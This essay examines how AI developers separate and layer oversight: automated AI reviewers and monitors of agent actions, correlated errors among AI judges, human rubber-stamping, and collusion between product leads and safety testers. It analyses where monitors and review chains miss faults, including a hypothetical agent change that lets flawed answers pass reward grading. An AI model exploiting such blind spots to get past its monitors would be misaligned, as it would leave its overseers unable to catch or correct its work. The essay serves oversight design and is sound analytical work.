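# Separating oversight functions inside AI developers, and keeping human review

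## Who checks whom at an AI developer

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, check their systems at many points before public release. Monitoring software screens the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs on the company's computers to carry out tasks with many steps. Engineers approve changes to code. Safety teams test finished models, committees decide whether to release them, directors supervise the managers, and outside organisations examine some of the evidence.

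Each of these jobs is an oversight function, meaning a defined job of checking, approving, monitoring or auditing work done by another person or an AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people drove every step of AI development for most of its history, and that the company now hands a growing share of those steps to AI systems. AI systems now do some of the checking too. Developers therefore have to decide which of their reviewers must stay independent of one another and which must be human.

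### One change, from proposal to audit

Suppose a developer is training its next model by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grading program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards answers that score well. Because grading is slow, an AI agent working on the training code proposes storing every score and reusing it when the same answer comes up again. But the new code mistakenly treats two answers as the same if their opening paragraphs match, so a long answer that starts well and ends in nonsense, or in a trick, can get the score of a good one.

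An automated reviewer (any AI system that approves, rejects or flags another AI system's actions or outputs) checks the proposal first. It runs the tests, all of which happen to use short answers, and passes the change. An engineer then opens the proposal, along with the agent's summary and the automated reviewer's verdict, and approves it. Weeks later, a safety team that has not seen the change evaluates the trained model for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour. A release committee reads the safety team's report and decides to launch. The chief executive informs the board. Finally, an assessor from an outside organisation examines the evidence behind the company's claim that the model is safe enough.

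Six reviewers have had some chance to catch the flaw, but only the automated reviewer and the engineer saw the code. The safety team worked from the model, the committee from the safety team's report, the board from management's account of the committee's decision, and the outside assessor from whatever the company handed over. Later reviewers see more of the consequences but less of the cause, and they rely heavily on other people's summaries.

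Not all six can stop an action. A review layer is a step in a decision chain at which a reviewer can stop or change an action, before or after it takes effect. The engineer and the committee are both review layers. A board that is merely told about a launch is a review layer only if the directors can reverse the decision and would learn of it in time. An assessor who can only publish an opinion performs an oversight function but is not a review layer.

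METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has examined parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its own models. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising a survey about internal use of its models. METR disagreed on a larger point in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews came after the reports they examined, and a published disagreement does not by itself hold back a model.

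The engineer's approval may be the weakest human step in the example, although it looks like the most solid. Human review means examination by a person who has the information, time and authority to reject the proposal. An engineer with forty proposals in the queue, a reassuring summary and a pass from the automated reviewer has the authority but may lack the time and information. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe systems in which a person's job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made, and they call the result "a veneer of human oversight". In their view, a company that reports a human in the loop has not demonstrated oversight until it explains which risk that person addresses, how the person would detect a failure, and why the person could act soon enough.

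### Before, during and after

A reviewer can approve an action before it happens, monitor it while it happens, or audit it afterwards. Manheim and Homewood call these stages ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post. They use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during deployment, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. Regulators and companies often don't separate the two, and neither does the broad definition of an oversight function above. The distinction is still useful in practice, because detecting a problem does not stop it unless someone has the means to intervene.

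A reviewer who approves an action beforehand has to foresee what it will do, which is hard for software. Manheim and Homewood argue that automated tests or formal proofs can check AI-written changes to complex systems, but that live human oversight of those changes is not meaningful, since even the people developing a system often do not understand what a change will affect. They base this on the nature of software and offer no experiment, so their argument does not show how often engineers miss such effects. It does fit the example. The scoring flaw appears only when long answers reach the grader, so an engineer who reads the change line by line could easily agree with every line.

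A person cannot usefully monitor a system in real time if it acts faster than they can understand and respond. If it acts slowly, they may grow bored or stop heeding alarms. Audits avoid this time pressure but require good records, an auditor who can recognise the failure, and damage that can be undone. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers the next day. A developer can pay to retrain a flawed model but cannot undo what the model has already done. Audits also have some preventive effect, because managers who expect one have a reason to be careful. Manheim and Homewood nonetheless judge after-the-fact methods insufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI systems.

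In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its own agents, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second monitor examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. The roughly 50 with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person.

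These counts are hard to interpret because a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what it should catch. To distinguish between these explanations, we need the miss rate, which is the share of harmful or faulty cases that a reviewer lets through. We can't calculate it from a count of blocked actions.

Whether a check comes before, during or after an action also depends on which action is meant. Anthropic's first monitor approves or blocks each command before it runs, but the agent's whole task may take hundreds of commands, so the monitor checks the task while it is under way. The safety team in the example tests only the trained model, weeks after the change to the training code took effect but before the release, and the test supplies the evidence for that release. Arguments about whether a company "reviews before acting" can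 go wrong just because it is unclear which action is meant.

### Four degrees of separation

Separation of duties means that whoever does a piece of work does not also approve or audit it. Bookkeepers have long followed this rule, so the clerk who requests a payment does not approve it. In the example, the agent does not approve its own change, so the developer formally follows the rule. But the automated reviewer might be the same model as the agent, run a second time with different instructions, and most people would hesitate to call that review independent.

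It helps to ask how far the reviewer stands from the reviewed. That distance is the degree of separation, and there are four:

- Another model call. The developer runs an AI system again to check what the first run produced. The second run starts fresh, without the first one's chain of reasoning, but if both use the same model they share its training and probably many of its blind spots.
- Another person. A colleague brings a different mind to the work and can ask awkward questions. The colleague may also have the same manager, the same deadline and the same hopes for the launch.
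- Another reporting line. The reviewer answers to someone other than the head of the project, who therefore cannot overrule the reviewer or set the reviewer's pay. Banks build on this in the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who challenge it, and an internal audit team that reports to the board. Everyone still works for one firm.
- Another institution. The reviewer has a different employer and can survive a quarrel with the developer. What such a reviewer gives up is familiarity and access, though some organisations try to recover both by placing their own staff inside the developer as embedded assessors.

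In the example, the automated reviewer is another model call, the engineer is another person, and the outside assessor belongs to another institution. The safety team and the release committee are harder to classify. A safety team has its own reporting line at some companies, but at others it may answer to the executive who is waiting for the model. The same executive can also sit on the release committee.

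Boards are even harder to classify. A US company must file a detailed account of itself with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The chief executive and the president also sit on the board, and after the share sale a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Such a board is further from the engineers than any safety team, but it isn't a separate institution like METR.

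More distant reviewers are more independent, but they also tend to know less about the work. A colleague at the next desk who understands the grading program might catch the scoring flaw in a minute, while a distinguished outside panel with a forty-page summary never would. A developer therefore cannot simply choose the most distant reviewer for every step.

### How much of the work AI now does

These arrangements would matter less if AI systems did only a small part of a developer's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on AI's share of that work depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and other developers' figures may differ.

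In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering its production codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, as The Decoder reported. By September the share had passed 90%, according to the amended share-sale filing that Rai summarised in early November in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. According to the same filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, whereas Anthropic had put the second-quarter figure at eight times. Either output rose more than fivefold in three months or the company counted different things, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work in any case.

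For reviewers, though, the volume of code matters most. An engineer who worked the same hours as in 2024 and gave each line the same attention would get through only about one line in 45. Anthropic reports that engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, but reallocating working hours can't close a gap that large.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI system does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. No task that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents and sorted them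 into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. The best-known figure for how far AI has taken over AI research therefore relies on another model call as its check, which is the lowest degree of separation.

On 5 November, METR released an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again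 with much uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

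Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it still leaves readers relying on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

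Five days later, in a second amendment to its filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but in both Anthropic was assessing itself.

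The filing also lists tasks for which Anthropic increasingly uses Claude, including writing and reviewing code, running experiments, and automating evaluations and safety audits. The same family of models can now propose the change in the example, approve it and help test the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) asks whether people's ability to oversee this kind of research can keep up as the research accelerates, and proposes metrics because existing data cannot settle the question.

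A developer designing such a chain faces three questions. Which mistakes and abuses does a second reviewer prevent that the first would let through? Which layers of human review should the developer keep once an automated reviewer can do the same job faster and more cheaply? How much independence can one firm create among people it employs and systems it owns, and when does it need a separate institution instead?

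## Catching mistakes: when a second reviewer helps

The simplest reason to add a second reviewer is that the first one makes mistakes. In the scoring flaw example, the automated reviewer passed the change because all its tests used short answers. An engineer would have caught the flaw by trying a long answer, but not by rerunning the same tests, however carefully. So a second reviewer's value depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch, and their overall accuracy is only a rough guide to that.

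### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose a change contains a fault. Let p₁ be the chance that the first reviewer misses it and p₂ the chance that the second one does. If the two err independently, the chance that both miss it is p₁ times p₂. In practice some faults are hard for everyone, so two reviewers tend to miss the same cases more often than chance would produce. These are correlated errors, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures them. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss carries no information about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. The full formula is:

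P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap in their misses. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so the large square root is the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations. Correlation is covariance divided by that product, and the covariance here is the chance that both miss minus p₁·p₂. The formula is a rearrangement of this definition, so it holds for any pair of reviewers.

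Take a first reviewer that misses 10% of faults. The second reviewer then makes the following difference:

| Second reviewer's miss rate | Correlation with the first (ρ) | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 5.6% |

If ρ is 0.5, which might describe a second run of the same model, the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the faults the first one missed. A person who misses twice as many faults as the model, but whose errors are independent of the model's, catches four-fifths of them. A less accurate human can therefore add more than a more accurate copy of the same model. This holds only if the correlation between the person's errors and the model's is below about 0.29, so this argument for human review depends on measuring that correlation.

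The example also assumes that both reviewers examine every change, that either can stop it alone, and that neither works differently because the other exists. It treats all faults as equally serious and accidental, but a person trying to slip bad code through would look for the faults that both reviewers miss. It also leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of sound changes, two independent reviewers together block 19%. With ρ = 0.5 for false alarms, they block 14.5%. Independent reviewers therefore catch more faults but also block more sound changes.

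### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers hoped for independent errors long before they had AI reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Each program checks the other, but the check can fail when both go wrong on the same input. Advocates of the method assumed this would almost never happen.

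Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simulated anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

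Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The shared faults appeared at both universities, so common teaching does not explain them well. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same faults as others.

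Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so capable people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. That second possibility would weaken a chain of reviewers, because the faults that reach the last reviewer would mostly be the kind that reviewers miss. The experiment covered only one problem and fairly short programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would predict, not that it never works.

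Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models in five coding tools to write programs in three languages, and kept the 48 that passed a screening like the original one. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

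Redundancy still helped a good deal. When the researchers let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a trio would have been below one. For a developer, a second or third check can be well worth adding even when errors are correlated, but multiplying the individual failure rates together will then badly overstate the safety of the combination.

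Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the faults in their own experiment came from the specification. The disagreement matters because a developer can improve a bad specification. If the engineer and the automated reviewer both work from the agent's summary of its change, a mistake in the summary can mislead both. Giving one of them only the code and the original request would remove that common cause without hiring anyone.

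### How alike AI reviewers are

AI models probably have more in common than 27 students, since their developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

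Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A developer that uses a rival's model for its second review may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

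This measure describes how similar two models' mistakes are when both are wrong, whereas the formula's ρ describes how often their mistakes coincide. Similarity still matters when a model judges answers by comparing them with the answer it would give, because it will pass a wrong answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same design.

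Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by both being right. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. To find it for one question, we multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, then add the products. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, if each model puts an average of 80% of its probability on the right answer and every question has four options, both pick the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 =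 0.64. They pick the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.013, so expected agreement is about 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are correlations, and the researchers note that to establish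 the cause they would need a way to make a model less similar but equally capable.

Several studies from 2026 estimate ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A standard formula, k/(1 + (k−1)ρ), converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

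Kohli's models are no longer the strongest available, and people disagree about many of the sentences, but newer evidence points the same way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judges from different providers correlated at 0.42 on one test, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. This fits the idea that a less accurate reviewer can contribute more, but effective votes measure only independence, so a panel can gain them and still reach worse verdicts if the added models are inaccurate enough.

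A majority vote is also a poor way to use reviewers whose job is to catch rare faults. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If any single reviewer can stop a change, one correct objection is enough, even when a majority vote would have overruled it. But each reviewer's false alarms also stop changes, and somebody has to sort them out.

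The most encouraging result for AI reviewers comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test much closer to actual reviewing. Researchers planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones six AI review systems found. Detections correlated at 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of systems. Two of the best systems correlated at 0.27 overall, and at only about 0.04 on errors in citations and numbers, where each was strongest. If two reviewers each missed 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.04, about 1.4% of faults would get past both. So a second AI reviewer won't necessarily repeat the first one's mistakes, and how a developer builds and instructs its reviewers can matter a great deal.

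### Do people and models miss the same things?

Direct measurements are rarer here. The best one comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), which collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, and used image generators to make 1,200 fake counterparts. Four AI models judged whether each picture was real, and 136 people without special training judged 20 pictures each. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same pictures, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. Correlations between people and models were lower, at 0.26 to 0.34.

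That is much lower but not zero. In the earlier example, if a human reviewer missed 20% of faults and correlated at 0.3 with the model, the two together would miss 5.6%. Adding a second model that misses 10% instead would leave between 6.9% and 8.6% missed, given the correlations among the four models. The human reviewer still helps more than the second model, but by much less than the 2% figure for independent reviewers suggests. These figures are only illustrative, because Tan and colleagues measured correctness on real and fake pictures together, while the formula needs the correlation between misses alone.

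The two groups also made different kinds of mistakes. The models never called a real picture fake, but missed more than half of the fakes. People missed 35% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 36% of the real pictures. On fakes from the hardest generator, people caught 48.5% and the models about 6%, but random guessing would catch half, so this result is not a strong case for adding people. A reviewer who guesses at random makes errors that are unrelated to anyone else's, so a low correlation alone is not evidence of skill.

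Scientific peer review offers more evidence with the same weakness. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared scores for 60 conference papers and found a correlation of 0.49 between two AI reviewers, 0.14 between human reviewers, and 0.15 between humans and AI systems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared pairs of comments on the same paper and found the same criticism in about 21% of pairs from different AI models and about 3% of pairs from different human reviewers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human reviewers raised an average of nine concerns per paper that no AI system had raised, often about scope, novelty or motivation. Most such comments have no answer key, so part of the variety among human reviewers may be noise. Still, people seem to look at different things, and an automated code reviewer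 could easily leave out a question like "why are we making this change at all?"

None of these studies measures how often engineers and AI reviewers miss the same faults in code. A developer could find out by planting known faults and having both review the changes without seeing each other's verdicts. If there were a hundred faults and each reviewer missed 10% of them, both would miss about one if their misses were independent, and five or six if their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.5. A test of this size would give only a rough estimate, but it would be enough to show whether the second reviewer catches most of what the first one misses.

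### When another layer lowers safety

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that a new reviewer doesn't affect how the existing reviewers work. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He argued that more guards could reduce security through what he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

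Adding a component can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that brings down all the components at once. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* retells two of Sagan's examples: an extra aircraft engine can explode and destroy the plane, and an extra bodyguard may be an infiltrator. For an AI developer, the danger comes from what a new reviewer can do besides reviewing. An automated reviewer that can edit code or read passwords gives an attacker another way in, while one that can only block a change adds much less risk.

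Social shirking means that each reviewer takes less care because others are also checking. Suppose one attentive reviewer misses 10% of faults, and adding a colleague makes both of them careless. By the formula, if their errors are independent, the pair does worse than the one attentive reviewer once each misses more than about 32% of faults. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 17%. Two similar reviewers who rely on each other can therefore easily be worse than one, and this reliance is likely to raise ρ as well.

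Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel better protected. If adding a second reviewer cuts the share of faults missed from 10% to 5.5%, but managers respond by approving twice as many changes of the same quality, the number of missed faults rises by a tenth. This is a real concern at a company where code output per engineer has grown as fast as Anthropic reports.

It is harder to establish how common these effects are. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often real guards behave that way. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added other effects, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team.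 It cited interviews suggesting that these had occurred at some American nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security. But Bunn thought that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that the arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought.

Bunn's reading seems right for AI developers too. Sagan's objection is strongest where reviewers see one another's verdicts, where each new reviewer receives broad access, or where managers use every gain in safety to speed up the work. The first condition applies to the engineer in the example, who opens a proposal already marked as passed. The developer could test whether this matters by showing the automated verdict on half of the planted faults and hiding it on the rest. If the engineer catches fewer faults when the verdict is visible, the simplest remedy is to hide it until the engineer has decided.

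## Conflicts of interest, collusion and concentrated power

The reviewers in these calculations make mistakes, but they report whatever they find. Even if every reviewer were accurate, a developer would have good reasons to keep its overseers separate. Someone who knows about a fault may gain by approving the release anyway or by keeping quiet, and a leader who controls every reviewer can ignore them all.

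### Judging a release one stands to gain from

Suppose a product lead will earn $100,000 in bonus and shares if a model launches on time, but would lose $1 million in future earnings if the model then caused a serious accident. The lead expects to gain financially from launching as long as the chance of an accident is below 10%. If the launch is worth $50 million to society as a whole and the accident would cost $5 billion, launching is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 1%. If the safety team correctly estimates it at 3%, the lead will want to launch and the public would want to wait, although nobody has made an error or lied.

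One remedy is to give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the launch. This is hard at an AI developer because these companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and the safety tester and the members of the release committee may hold shares too.

The firm as a whole also has a conflict of interest. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) modelled a company that can reduce accident risk by taking costly precautions. Because the company cannot pay for damage beyond its assets, it has too little reason to take them. They note that no insurer would fully cover the largest industrial accidents. Moving the decision from the product lead to the board can bring the 10% threshold closer to 1%, but the directors still answer for a company that would bear only part of the harm.

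### What silence is worth

A reviewer who starts with no stake in a launch can later acquire one. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published in a journal the following year, gave economists their standard model of how this happens. In the model, a principal owns the organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. At an AI developer, these might be the board, the product lead and the head of safety testing.

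In Tirole's model, the agent knows how productive he is, but the principal does not. An agent with an easy task can therefore pass it off as a hard one and work less for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the agent's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the supervisor can lie only by claiming to have found nothing.

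When the supervisor's evidence would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to lie about it, up to the amount that the truth would cost the agent. The principal can prevent the deal only by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's best offer. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that meet this condition, since the principal could replace any contract that leaves room for a side deal with one that offers the same rewards openly. But meeting the condition costs money, so the principal may also accept less efficient work to reduce what the agent would gain by hiding the evidence. Tirole concluded more generally that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

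Suppose the head of testing has found a serious fault, and reporting it would cost the product lead the $100,000. The lead can offer favours worth up to that amount, such as support for a promotion or a larger share of the company's computing power. Favours lose value in passing, so say that 60% arrives, or $60,000. There is a 10% chance that someone later exposes the deal, which would cost the tester $200,000, so the expected penalty is $20,000. Silence is worth $40,000 to the tester, and the board has to make an honest report worth at least that much. The board can also change the other numbers:

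| Situation | Value of the favour to the tester | Expected penalty | Gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| The lead's stake in the launch falls to $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Only 30% of a favour's value arrives | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| The chance of exposure rises to 30% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

If a delay would also cut the value of the tester's own shares by $30,000, the gain from silence in every row rises by $30,000, and the tester has a reason to keep quiet even if no one offers a favour. Friendship has a similar effect, because a tester who cares a fifth as much about the lead's losses as about their own will count the lead's $100,000 loss as $20,000.

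A reward for reporting faults is the riskiest of these remedies, because the assumption that testers can't forge evidence often fails. A program that crashes is hard evidence, but "this model seems too willing to deceive users" is a judgment. A tester who earned $40,000 for each fault would find more faults, including doubtful ones, and could threaten to report them unless the lead paid. Reducing the lead's stake or raising the chance of exposure doesn't create this problem.

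The tester could also agree not to look for faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Suppose, in the example, that one model in five has a fault and that searching costs the tester $2,000 in effort. With a reward of $40,000 for a report, searching is worth $8,000 minus $2,000, or $6,000. The lead would pay up to $20,000 to avoid the search, and $12,000 of that would reach the tester. After an expected penalty of $4,000, not looking is worth $8,000 to the tester. The reward therefore has to rise to $50,000, even though $40,000 was enough to stop the tester from hiding a fault already found. If the search cost nothing, $40,000 would be enough to prevent both. A developer can therefore make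 it harder to bribe testers to skip safety tests by making the tests quick and routine.

*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving the middle layers of an organisation more discretion can prevent deals between managers and workers, provided that collusion reduces what the organisation produces and the parties hold different information. It offers this as a reason why private corporations are usually more efficient than large public bureaucracies. By the same argument, a head of testing who can only complete a standard form is not necessarily safer from capture than one who can delay a launch.

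### Dividing the evidence

The principal can employ two supervisors instead of paying one supervisor more. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing regulatory tasks and information among several regulators can protect against capture even when none of them is public-spirited. Each regulator holds only part of the evidence, so it doesn't know exactly how much the company would pay to hide that evidence.

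Suppose that one fault costs the product lead $100,000 in delay, and two faults cost only $130,000 because the first already makes the launch late. A tester who looks for both kinds of fault knows how much the lead would save if the findings were hidden, and can ask for up to that amount to stay silent. Suppose instead that one tester looks only for faults that help hackers, another looks only for faults that help people make weapons, and neither knows what the other has found. If the first tester finds a fault, hiding it saves the lead $100,000 when the second tester has nothing to report, but only $30,000 when the second tester is about to report a fault too.

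The first tester doesn't know which is true, so they can be sure of a deal only by asking for $30,000. At 60%, that is worth $18,000, less than the expected penalty of $20,000. The tester therefore does better by reporting the fault, and the board doesn't need to offer a reward.

The information barrier's protection against collusion depends on the first tester wanting to be sure that the lead will accept an offer. Laffont and Martimort say that their result still holds if the agent's preferences or the timing change, as long as regulators make only offers that the agent would accept in every case. If the second tester finds a fault one time in five, the first could ask for $100,000 and expect the lead to agree four times in five. The first tester would then gain $40,000 if the lead agrees, or $32,000 on average. The tester may still hold back, because a lead who refuses would be a witness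 to the offer. The barrier therefore works best when people are cautious, and it stops working if the two testers share their findings.

Hiriart and colleagues studied a different division, between a monitor who inspects a company before an accident and one who investigates afterwards. Both check whether the company took proper care. If one monitor does both jobs, the company can split its bribe across the two occasions, which makes it easier to pass because difficulty rises faster than the amount. If the difficulty grows with the square of the amount, two bribes of $50,000 are together half as hard to pass as one of $100,000. When someone else investigates afterwards, the company and the first monitor also risk the investigator discovering their deal. Hiriart and colleagues concluded that capture costs less to prevent when the two jobs are separated, so both kinds of monitoring should take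 place more often.

Hiriart and colleagues point to Canada, where the Department of Transport once ran airports, licensed crews, enforced safety rules and also investigated air accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, merged two offices that had set safety policy and carried out safety oversight, a decision Hiriart and colleagues questioned. These cases illustrate the model of separate oversight but do not test it, since safety before and after the change was not compared in either case. For an AI developer, the model implies that whoever approved a release should not lead the investigation if something goes wrong.

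### Giving opposed causes to different people

So far the supervisor's job has been to find evidence against the agent. But a release decision needs evidence on both sides, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be hard to motivate one person to look for both.

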